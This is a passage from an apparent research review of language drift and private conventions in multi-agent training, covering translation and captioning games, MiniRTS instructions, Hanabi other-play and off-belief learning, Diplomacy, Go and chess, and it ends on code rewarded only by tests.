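| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

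Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level. But its lead over supervised self-play at weight 1 was small, and the length limit alone recovered most of the English score lost during task training. Part of the measured drift was padding, such as the long rows of full stops that the task-trained sender added to its captions. By the language model's score, the shortened messages were still almost as unnatural as the full ones.

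The method also failed on unfamiliar words, because a sender can't learn a missing word by imitating its own earlier output. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the sender trained on the task alone wrote "a man thththththththdeacdeaacc", and the one trained with seeded iterated learning wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". The pretrained sender had also mistranslated the caption, as "a man named after a rock man".

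### The supervised variant

Later in 2020, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues) examined how each method failed in longer runs. With supervised self-play, the English lasted for about 150,000 updates and then reproducibly suffered a sudden collapse. Weighting imitation more heavily delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, and its sender's sentences scored as regular under a language model, but the sender became worse at predicting human translators' captions, giving them a low probability.

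The supervised variant combines the two. The teacher trains on both the task and the original human translations, and the student then imitates the teacher as before. In the experiments, this avoided the late collapse, gave the highest English score of the methods compared and kept the German score about level with the others. It also improved the fit to human captions, though supervised self-play still fit them better.

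The collapse may have happened because the two training goals came into conflict. The human translations were of talks, while the task used photo captions. Early in supervised self-play, the parameter changes that would improve the task were roughly unrelated to those that would improve imitation, but when the English collapsed, the two began to point in opposite directions. The supervised variant didn't show this pattern. Lu and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the conflict would cause drift, and the timing alone can't rule out that the drift caused the conflict. They also tried a simpler combination, in which the student imitated a mixture of human and teacher sentences, but it was unstable and never did as well.

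### A later attempt to reproduce the results

The game remained a small benchmark for remedies, and a later study casts doubt on some of the earlier figures. For *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues worked for months with the inventors of seeded iterated learning but couldn't reproduce its benefits in their own code. With newer transformer networks, seeded iterated learning reached 28.2 for German and 27.3 for English, below the 33.2 and 29.6 from the task reward alone. The student never outperformed its teacher, and they suspect that a difference in the pretrained networks is the reason. The favourable results therefore rest on two papers by the same group, and nobody has shown which starting conditions the method needs.

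The drift was also much smaller. With recurrent networks like those used earlier, training on the task reward alone lowered the English score by 2.6 points, compared with nearly 15 in both earlier studies. Noukhovitch and colleagues think the earlier teams trained for too long, and that the English kept decaying after the German had stopped improving. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues say they used the German score to decide when to stop training, and Lu and colleagues took their figures from the point where the German was best. Noukhovitch and colleagues also started with better translators and calculated BLEU differently. Still, a sixfold difference between versions of the same game suggests that the amount of drift depends heavily on details of training that have little to do with the reward.

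Their own remedy, Elastic Reset, keeps a running average of the sender's parameters during training. Every so often it replaces the sender with this average, which has drifted less, and restarts the average from the original network. With transformers, this method scored 32.9 for German and 36.3 for English, and the English score matched that of a sender that had never trained on the task. Continuing to imitate human translations came fairly close, with 32.2 for German and 35.2 for English.

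### What each remedy needs

Every version of the game needs German captions for the reward, but the remedies differ in what else they require. The training times come from Lu and colleagues and are for 200,000 updates, which took 17 hours with no remedy.

| Remedy | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| Language-model term | English text, preferably of the same kind as the messages |
| Image term | A photograph for every caption, and captioned photographs to train the matching network |
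| Supervised self-play | The original human translations throughout training; 24 hours |
| Seeded iterated learning | No further data, but repeated copying and imitation; 18 hours |
| Supervised variant | The original human translations as well as the copying and imitation; 24 hours |
| Elastic Reset | A stored average and a copy of the original network; very little computation |

None of these remedies trains on the English reference captions, so all of them could be used where no reference translation exists. But the language-model term does almost nothing to protect meaning, and the image term protects only what a photograph can show, so it would be of little use in a negotiation or a mathematical proof. Continued imitation ties words to their meanings only as far as the human examples resemble the task. Seeded iterated learning and Elastic Reset can preserve what the network had learned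 before the game began, but neither has an outside check on whether a message is right.

Losing the English reference would matter most when choosing the settings. Supervised self-play produced nearly identical German scores at weights of 0.1 and 1, but the English score was 19.2 at the lower weight and 29.7 at the higher. Someone who saw only the German scores would have no reason to choose the readable version. Scoring the messages with a language model would have separated these two cases, but it would miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

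Human readers can catch such errors if they understand the source. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English captions. When they could see the French, people preferred seeded iterated learning to the pretrained sender in 60 per cent of comparisons. Without the French, they preferred the pretrained sender in 59 per cent. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but we would expect this reversal if readers who can't see the source judge mainly by grammar.

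## Image descriptions and instructions whose words change meaning

A grammar check would have caught much of the drift in the translation game, but two later experiments produced drift in messages that were mostly good English. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained programs to describe pictures. In 2021, a group from MIT and Facebook trained one program to give instructions to another in a strategy game.

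### Telling two pictures apart

In the DeepMind study that classified drift as structural, semantic or pragmatic, Lazaridou and colleagues used 10,000 cartoon scenes with about six human captions each. For the harder version of their game, they paired scenes that looked alike. When one person sent another a random caption of the target, the second person picked the right scene in 81 per cent of rounds. When the first person could see both scenes and choose the most helpful caption, the figure was 97 per cent. Choosing what to mention therefore helps a good deal, but a program that only imitates captions doesn't learn to do it, because it never sees the other scene.

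The researchers trained several kinds of speaker, with rewards from a listener that was learning at the same time:

- One speaker started with no English and learned from reward alone, using 100 arbitrary symbols.
- Reward fine-tuning started from a captioning model, which had learned from human captions, and changed it by policy gradient, with or without a KL penalty.
- Multi-task training combined the reward with continued imitation of human captions, at a weight of 0.1 or 1.
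- Reranking left the captioning model unchanged. The model proposed 20 captions, and a small extra network learned from the reward which one to send.

The reranking network had two designs. A direct reranker scored how well each caption suited the pair of pictures. One version also favoured captions to which the captioning model assigned a high probability. A predictive reranker estimated which picture a listener would choose after reading each caption.

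The table shows how often each speaker's own listener and human listeners found the target in the harder game. The grammar score is the log-probability of a message under a language model that isn't given the pictures. The meaning score comes from a model that is given the target. On both scores, values closer to zero are better.

| Speaker | Own listener | People | Grammar score | Meaning score |
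|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, no English | 98% | 50% | – | – |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.63 | −7.72 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442.00 | −279.55 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.75 | −10.78 |
| Multi-task, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −18.08 | −19.67 |
| Multi-task, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.68 | −10.64 |
| Direct reranker | 92% | 81% | −10.18 | −8.79 |
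| Direct reranker, favouring likely captions | 91% | 78% | −8.95 | −7.94 |
| Predictive reranker | 83% | 86% | −10.02 | −8.59 |

The speaker without English did best with its own listener, but people could only guess what its symbols meant. The fine-tuned and multi-task speakers also did better with their own listeners than the captioning model did, but people understood them less well than they understood the captioning model. The KL penalty fixed most of the grammar but raised people's success only from 62 to 69 per cent.

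Reranking worked better because it limits how far the reward can move the speaker. The reranker chooses from 20 captions proposed by the captioning model, so no caption can become more than 20 times as likely as before, however well the listener responds to it. The KL divergence from the captioning model therefore can't exceed log 20, or about 3. A caption with a probability of one in a million can be chosen at most 20 times in a million, so gibberish stays rare. But a factor of 20 is enough to change how the speaker uses words. The captioning model sometimes makes mistakes, and a reranker can learn to select the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The tent "in the tree" came from the direct reranker.

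The two automatic scores did not reliably predict what people understood. The direct reranker that favoured likely captions scored almost as well as the captioning model on both grammar and meaning, but its own listener did 13 points better than people. The predictive reranker scored slightly worse on both, but people understood it best. Each human figure comes from 400 rounds, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the difference here is eight points.

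### How true captions can carry a private meaning

An invented example shows how a convention like the one behind "Mike has a hat" can work. Suppose every picture has one true caption about Mike and another about Jenny. The speaker sends the Mike caption if the target is the brighter of the two pictures, and the Jenny caption if it is the darker. The listener can see both pictures, so once it has learned the rule, it always picks the target. A person who doesn't know the rule can only guess if the caption fits both pictures.

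Ordinary training can produce such a rule from a small coincidence. If the speaker happens to send Mike captions slightly more often for bright targets, the listener earns more reward by choosing the bright picture more often when it reads a Mike caption. The speaker then earns slightly more reward for sending Mike captions for bright targets, so it sends more of them, which in turn strengthens the listener's preference for the bright picture.

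Lazaridou and colleagues found that, with the speaker limited to human captions, pragmatic drift grew as reward training changed more of the speaker and listener. When training changed only the reranker, the trained listener succeeded in 88 per cent of rounds and people in 92 per cent. When it also changed the speaker's image-recognition network, the figures were 92 and 90 per cent. When it changed the listener's image network as well, they were 96 and 88 per cent. People's success rate fell by only four points across these conditions, so the practical harm was small.

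### Swapping the meanings of two instructions

A speaker and listener can also exchange the meanings of two words outright. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analysed this possibility in a game with two buttons. Mike Lewis had led the Facebook negotiation project. One program, the instructor, sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". A second program, the executor, reads the message and pushes a button. A triangle calls for the red button and a square for the blue one. The reward depends on the shape and the button, but not on the message, so two languages work perfectly:

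| Language | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| English | "push red" → red button | "push blue" → blue button |
| Swapped | "push blue" → red button | "push red" → blue button |

If only one program swaps the meanings, the pair always pushes the wrong button. If both swap them, they lose nothing.

Whether training ends in English or in the swapped language depends on where it starts. Let `i` be the probability that the instructor sends the correct English message, and `e` the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both follow English or both reverse it, so with a reward of 1 for the right button and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward is

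`i · e + (1 − i) · (1 − e)`

The slope of this reward is `2e − 1` with respect to `i`, and `2i − 1` with respect to `e`. Each program therefore moves towards English if the other follows English more than half the time, and away from it if less.

Suppose the executor has learned some English from people and starts at 0.6, while the instructor starts at 0.3. The instructor's slope is +0.2 and the executor's is −0.4, so the executor loses its English twice as fast as the instructor gains it. They end up with the swapped language and a perfect score. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever `i + e` is less than 1 at the start. With an executor at 0.6, any instructor that starts below 0.4 leads to a swap. With an executor at 0.9, only an instructor that starts below 0.1 leads to a swap.

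### Many tasks with one vocabulary

The proposed remedy is to train on a second task that uses the same two messages but reverses the buttons, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own instructor, but both instructors command the same executor. According to the theorem, the executor then always ends up following English if four conditions hold:

- The executor starts with `e` above one half.
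- Both instructors start with the same value of `i`, whatever it is.
- Each program has only one adjustable number, as in the example above.
- Training follows the gradient of the combined reward in infinitely small steps.

The earlier numbers show why. Both instructors start at 0.3, so they usually send "push blue" for a triangle. This is wrong in the first task, where it pulls the executor away from English with a slope of −0.4, and right in the second, where it pulls the executor towards English with a slope of +0.4. The pulls cancel, so the executor initially stays at 0.6. Because it still usually does what the words say, the first instructor learns to send "push red" for a triangle and the second learns to send "push blue" more consistently. The combined reward then favours an executor that follows English.

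A shared vocabulary also means that the average reward falls if one pair changes a meaning alone. If the executor and the first instructor swapped the two messages, every order from the second instructor would fail, and the average reward would fall to half. With ten tasks and ten instructors, it would fall to a tenth.

But the swapped language still earns full reward if the executor and all the instructors adopt it. The theorem shows only that training won't reach that language from the starting points it covers. It also depends on the instructors starting alike. If the first instructor started at 0.1 and the second at 0.9, each would usually reverse English in its own task. By the same equations, they would lead an executor that started at 0.6 to adopt the swapped language.

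### Orders in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues then tested multitask training in MiniRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, build units such as spearmen, archers and dragons, and try to destroy the opponent's town centre. They had records of 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. An instructor model and an executor model first learned to imitate these people, then trained together on a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The instructor could send only the 500 most common human instructions, so every message remained ordinary English and any drift had to be in its meaning.

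To create further tasks, the researchers changed how effective each type of unit was against the others. Each set of rules had its own instructor. The instructors started as identical copies and shared one executor. To test for drift, the researchers paired the trained executors with instructors they hadn't trained with. An executor that had kept the human meanings of words should do better with an unfamiliar instructor than one that had drifted. The table gives the percentage of games won against a fixed set of computer opponents. Both executors trained on the original rules, and the multitask executor also trained on two other sets.

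| Instructor | Rules in the test | Single-task executor | Single-task executor, three times the training | Multitask executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor's own | Original | 65.7 | 86.9 | 76.5 |
| Imitation of people only | Original | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained separately | Variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained separately | Variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained separately | Variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

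With the unfamiliar instructors, the multitask executor won 12 to 15 percentage points more often than the single-task executor. However, it had played three times as many games, because it trained for the full number under each of three sets of rules. Compared with a single-task executor that had played the same total, its lead was 1.5 to 4.2 points, and the smallest difference may be due to chance. When the executors played with their own instructors, the single-task executor with extra training did better. The experiment therefore supports a modest benefit from multitask training in this game, less than the complete protection in the theorem.

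Drift explains only part of the fall in win rate with an unfamiliar instructor, because an instructor that only imitates people also gives poorer orders. A pair trained only by imitation won just 30.3 per cent of games. Jacob and colleagues tested drift more directly by ordering the executors to build a named unit and recording what they built. They added up the probabilities of building the wrong unit across the different orders, and got 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one, where perfect obedience would give zero. They don't report the total before reward training, so it isn't clear how much of the disobedience came from the reward.

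The meaning of "swordman" changed more than that of other unit names, and the executor often built spearmen when told to build swordmen. Jacob and colleagues point out that spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules, so an executor that misreads the order wins more often. This part of the drift was therefore useful, unlike the two-button swap, which earns no more than English does. A KL penalty or further imitation would have had to outweigh that advantage. Changing the rules addresses the cause more directly, because a misreading that helps under one set of rules may hurt under another.

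### How the remedies compare

The remedies differ mainly in what they keep fixed. Reranking keeps the speaker's language model fixed, which protects grammar well but can't stop a listener from learning private meanings. Reranking also needs a model that already proposes suitable messages, so Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a general language model whose samples often have nothing to do with the task.

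Another option is to train the listener on human captions and then freeze it. When Lazaridou and colleagues used such a listener instead of one that kept learning, people's success rate rose from 69 to 75 per cent with the fine-tuned speaker that had a KL penalty, and from 81 to 86 per cent with the direct reranker. It hardly changed with the predictive reranker and fell from 71 to 68 per cent with the multi-task speaker.

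A speaker can still exploit a frozen listener's mistakes, as with the fixed partners in the negotiation game. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained speakers to identify one of three pictures of coloured shapes for a listener. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, a speaker succeeded in 98 per cent of training games with its frozen listener but only 37 per cent with a new one (guessing would give 33 per cent). Only 1 per cent of its tokens belonged to the vocabulary for describing the shapes. The listener had never learned to be uncertain about unfamiliar text, so the speaker found nonsense that the listener interpreted with confidence. Averaging the judgements of 30 separately trained listeners raised the share of shape-describing tokens to 48 per cent and made the speaker much more successful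 with new listeners, because the 30 listeners disagreed about nonsense.

With a better listener, training that moves captions away from human ones can even help readers. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, rewarded a captioning model when CLIP, a frozen network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, could use its caption to pick out the target from 100 photographs. On a collection of web images, the model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the human captions, fell from 7.3 to 3.9. Yet people asked to find the target among ten similar images succeeded 47.6 per cent of the time with the new captions, 42.8 per cent with the human ones and 36.2 per cent with those of the original model. The human captions came from web pages and were often vague, such as "digital art selected for the #". The trained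 model described the same picture as "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

Like multitask training, training with a varied population aims to make many partners depend on the same words. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) kept copies of speakers and listeners from throughout training. They taught a listener to understand all the speakers, and a speaker to be understood by all the listeners. The resulting programs communicated almost as well with partners from separate training runs as with their own, and people understood them better than programs trained by earlier methods, including seeded iterated learning. The training also used 5,000 human captions, because without them the population could settle on a shared code of its own.

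The same limitation applies to checking whether agents agree on what their terms mean. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events and restricting them to the terms they apply in the same way. This reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51 per cent. Such a test would expose a swap of two words made by only one agent, but it would miss a swap made by both unless it included someone who used the words normally.

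People can provide that outside reference by taking part in training. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), a program wrote instructions for human players who moved around a landscape collecting cards. If a player departed from the planned route but believed they had followed the instruction, the researchers trained the program to use those words for the route the player had taken. This ties the words to what people understand by them. Over 14 rounds of training, the share of instructions that led people to complete the intended task rose from 44.7 to 79.3 per cent.

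The program nevertheless came to use a smaller vocabulary and more often left out landmarks that players needed. Of every 100 faulty instructions, 8 gave too little information in the first round and 26 in the last. Because faulty instructions had become much rarer, the share of all instructions with this fault rose from about 5.5 to 7 per cent. Kojima and colleagues suggest that players may have made up for missing details by exploring, in which case the omissions wouldn't have lowered the reward.

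The 1,445 games cost $2,895, or about $2 each. At that price, human partners for the 15,000 games in one standard MiniRTS training run would cost about $30,000. People can also adapt to a program's odd usage. Gupta and colleagues avoided giving anyone consecutive games with the same program, in case players learned its habits, such as always calling cats onions. Kojima and colleagues tested for adaptation by bringing back their original program in the final round. It succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time, almost the same as at the start, so the improvement had come from the program rather than from players gaining experience.

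## Hanabi, Diplomacy and Go: play that people cannot read

A move in a game can carry a message even when the players don't speak. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, depends on such messages because players see their partners' cards but not their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI, and researchers have since used it to study conventions that only partners who trained together understand.

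### What a hint means

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every card in one partner's hand that matches it. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and under the official rules it scores zero if it loses all three.

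Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose the red 1 is on the table and Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red. It could be any red card, but Ann had little reason to use a hint on a useless one, so Ben expects it to be the red 2 and plays it. Even beginners make this inference in their first game.

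Experienced players also use a trick called the finesse. Suppose no one has played a red card yet and Carl holds the red 2. Ann gives Carl a hint that will lead him to play it too early. Ben, whose turn comes before Carl's, sees this and concludes that Ann expects him to play the red 1 first, and that the red 1 must be his newest card. Ben plays that card and Carl then plays the red 2, so a single hint gets two cards played.

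### A code that only one pair understands

In self-play, a program learns by playing with copies of itself, and the only reward is the team's score. This can produce conventions such as "hinting red means play the second card" (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021, *Off-Belief Learning*), even though the second card need not be red.

Such a code is arbitrary. Suppose each of the five colours stands for one of the five positions in a partner's hand, so that red might mean "play your second card" and blue "play your fourth". There are 120 ways to match colours with positions, and all work equally well if both players use the same one. Training settles on one because the reward reinforces small coincidences, as with the invented captions about Mike and Jenny. Two programs that settle on codes independently will agree, on average, about only one colour in five. The other four will lead a player to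 play the wrong card, and three failed plays can end the game.

Actual codes are less tidy, partly because a player can't name a colour that is missing from the partner's hand. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found one program that hinted a particular colour to make its partner discard the first card. A program from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

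Pairing programs from separate runs is called cross-play. Bard and colleagues tried it with ten programs that had each scored at least 20 when playing with copies of itself. The scores fell sharply, and some programs scored almost nothing with any of the others. One program used colour hints to mean that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

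However, separate runs don't always produce different codes. Rainbow, a second training method in the same study, repeatedly led to nearly the same convention, in which a number hint usually meant that the newest card was playable. Rainbow programs remembered only the last move, which Bard and colleagues suggest left fewer conventions to choose from. A high cross-play score therefore shows that programs share a convention, but not that people would recognise it.

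### Other-play

Other-play trains a program to avoid choices that a stranger couldn't predict. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, but which one varies from run to run. Two strangers choosing at random among the nine would match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one with its value, so both can choose it without prior agreement.

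Ordinary self-play maximises the score of player A with player B. Other-play maximises

`average over all relabellings f of score(A, f(B))`

*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that Hanabi has 120 relabellings, the permutations of its five colours, which change names without changing the game. During training, each player sees the colours in a different random permutation, so one player's red may be the other's blue. This breaks a code in which red means the second card, because the partner may receive the hint as blue. A hint that means "the card I'm pointing at is playable" still works, because changing the colours doesn't change which card the hint points at.

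The table gives the average scores from the 2020 experiments. The extra task required the program to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or neither.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play lowered self-play scores by at most 0.04 points, because many codes are about equally good and training can pick one that still works after relabelling. In the lever game, it lowered the score by 0.1 points, a tenth of the reward.

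Other-play leaves some arbitrary codes in place. One program trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works under any permutation of the colours. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to learned symmetries that go beyond relabelling.

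Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, also played one game with each of two bots, without knowing anything about how the bots worked. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with a bot trained by other-play, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with one trained by self-play. When different people played the same deck with the two bots, the other-play bot did better on 15 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

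This supports other-play, but it also shows that cross-play is a limited substitute for testing with people. The self-play bot scored 20.99 with programs that differed only in the random numbers used in training, more than twice its score with people. Even the other-play bot did much worse with people than with copies of itself, although the human games used a more generous rule that let teams keep their points after losing all their lives.

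### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning changes how a program interprets its partner's past moves. When Ben receives a hint, he can work out what he probably holds from

`P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hand) · P(facts in the hint | hand) · P(Ann chooses this hint | hand)`

Conventions enter through the last factor. If Ann gives colour hints only for playable cards, that factor is zero for any hand in which the hinted card isn't playable. Off-belief learning trains Ben as if Ann had chosen all her past moves at random, which makes the factor the same for every hand. It then cancels out, so Ben's beliefs depend only on the literal facts. But the method also assumes that both players will play well from now on, so the program learns to give hints that are useful when taken literally.

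Hu and colleagues (2021) show the difference in a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

Self-play programs use the light as a code for the animal and score 10 with their own copies. In some runs "on" means a dog and in others a cat, so programs from separate runs score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest, averaging near zero. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. A guess would then earn zero on average, so he declines to guess and gets 0.5. Alice does better by spending 5 points to show him the animal, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any partner trained this way. Avoiding an arbitrary code therefore halves the best possible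 score.

Trainers can repeat the procedure to bring conventions back. The level 2 program interprets past moves as if the level 1 program had made them, so it can infer that its partner tends to give hints about useful cards. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one correct result, so separate runs should develop the same conventions, except where training introduces errors.

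The table gives results for two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with Clone Bot, a network trained to imitate about 241,000 human games. The self-play programs come from the earlier study and use a different network, so their row is only roughly comparable to the others.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
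| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Playing without conventions lowered the score by about three points, but by level 4 the difference had almost disappeared. This suggests that conventions arise in Hanabi because they are useful, but that which convention arises is largely accidental. Useful change and unconstrained change, two of the proposed causes of language drift, therefore operate together.

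Clone Bot is only a substitute for human partners. It scores about 21 with copies of itself, which share its habits, and much less with even the level 4 program.

### Conventions that people teach each other

Human players can be harder to read than these programs. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) calculates the exact probability that each card played would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and subtracts the actual failure rate. A large difference suggests that players relied on conventions, although a partner who prefers to point out playable cards also produces one.

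The difference was 1.6 percentage points for the level 1 off-belief program, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people. Most of the level 5 figure came from one rule, playing a card as soon as the partner named its colour. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, those plays had a 41.1 per cent chance of failing, but only 0.8 per cent failed. People followed the same rule about as successfully.

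The finesse accounts for much of the difference between people and programs. In 193 cases, a player saw a colour hint about a different card and immediately played a card they had received no hint about. Judged only by the literal content of the hints, these plays had a 69.6 per cent risk of failure, but only 5.7 per cent failed. The level 5 program rarely made such plays. Networks trained to imitate people kept the conventions that people and programs share but lost those specific to people, which is another reason to be cautious about results with Clone Bot.

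These players belonged to an online community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. An outsider watching a finesse would probably be baffled but could look up the rule. The conventions a program develops through self-play have no such guide, and the next training run may produce different conventions.

Fukushima and Puphal also removed conventions from the level 5 program without retraining it. When they stopped it from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the score fell by two points, but the program made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they blocked eight kinds of convention one at a time, the drops in score added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. The program could often use another convention in place of the blocked one, so removing one strange usage doesn't necessarily remove the information it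 carried.

### Diplomacy

Unlike Hanabi partners, who share a goal, the seven players in Diplomacy are rivals, but an attack often needs support from another player's army. Each player commands a European power, and all reveal their orders at the same time. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can train a program to an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The program then can't do worse than the equilibrium result against any opponent, even one unlike its training partner. This guarantee doesn't extend to seven-player Diplomacy, where a program can play well among its own copies and still fail among people who expect different alliances and responses.

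*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned without human games and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, a program trained from scratch played in a way that was incompatible with programs that had started from human games.

The researchers also started self-play with a model of human play, which proposed moves for the program to consider. If this model kept learning and fed its new proposals back into self-play, the program easily moved away from strategies that worked with human-like opponents. The program did better against these opponents when the researchers kept the original human proposals during self-play or stopped training early. Keeping the proposals fixed worked much like reranking did for captions.

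An earlier program, described in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), had stayed even closer to human play. It first learned to imitate human games, then improved each move by searching ahead, assuming that everyone would follow its model of human play for the rest of the game. It ranked in the top 2 per cent of players in anonymous games on a popular website.

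*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) combined self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of human play, much like the KL penalty for language models. The researchers entered four programs in a tournament with 62 people, and each program played 50 games. Two of the programs were versions of Diplodocus, which used the new method, and both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

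The tournament shows that a program can stay close to human habits and still beat people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the programs differed in other ways. A penalty that lowers a program's score when it plays with its own copies may raise its score when it plays with people.

### Language models in social games

Some recent work trains language models in games that players win by talking. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a game based on *Among Us*, in which a crew must identify a hidden impostor. Training rewarded messages for influencing the other players' beliefs about who the impostor was. The crew won about twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning, and its discussions included accusations and evidence. The reward came from trained listeners, as in the picture game, so the win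 rate doesn't measure whether people would draw the same conclusions from the messages.

Language models don't seem to develop a shorthand from conversation alone. When people repeatedly describe the same objects to each other, their descriptions usually become shorter. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that none of the off-the-shelf models it tested did this. After further training, models wrote shorter messages, used them more consistently, and were almost as accurate as the original models. Their behaviour also became more like people's, so learning to form conventions doesn't have to make a model harder for people to follow.

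### Go and chess

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than experts would normally play in that position. DeepMind put the chance of a human player choosing this move at one in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but the stone proved valuable later and AlphaGo won the game.

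Move 37 surprised experts, but it didn't break any agreed meaning, because AlphaGo had no partner who needed to interpret the stone. The move's value came from the stone's position on the board, so experts could study it by playing out the possible continuations. Studying the cards in Hanabi the same way wouldn't reveal why a red hint should mean the second card, because the only reason is that both players act on that meaning.

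An unfamiliar skill can be taught by example. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned by self-play without human games. They turned these ideas into sets of example positions and showed them to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions.

The study included only four players, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would work for others. It tested them on positions chosen to illustrate the ideas and did not measure their results in competitive games. The researchers had also selected ideas that another chess network could learn from examples, so the result doesn't show that people could learn everything in AlphaZero's play.

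Replacing the other player helps to distinguish a private code from an unfamiliar skill. In Hanabi, the scores of self-play programs fell from about 24 points to 2.5 with new partners, so much of their success depended on a code. A pair of programs that has swapped the meanings of two instructions also depends on a code. A strong move in Go or chess remains strong against a new opponent, even if nobody understands it at first. Diplomacy can involve both, since a program may find better tactics and also rely on expectations that only its own copies share. A poor result with strangers in Diplomacy doesn't show whether the program was signalling in code or had misjudged how others would respond.

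## Code and worked solutions rewarded only for being correct

A program has to run correctly, and eventually a person has to repair or extend it. Tests check whether the program gives the right outputs on chosen inputs, and speed measurements record how long it takes to run. Neither result changes if a maintainer can't follow the code.

Code leaves less room for private conventions than Hanabi does, because a processor carries out each instruction in the same way whoever wrote it. But comments and variable names don't affect the result. A function that subtracts a discount from a price but stores the discount as `tax` passes every test and runs just as fast as a correctly labelled version, so a reward for tests and speed doesn't directly prevent semantic drift in the names. A language model does read its own earlier code as it writes, so a misleading name might cause a bug later and reduce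 the reward. This gives the model some reason to keep names it can follow, but a human maintainer may need more help than the model does.

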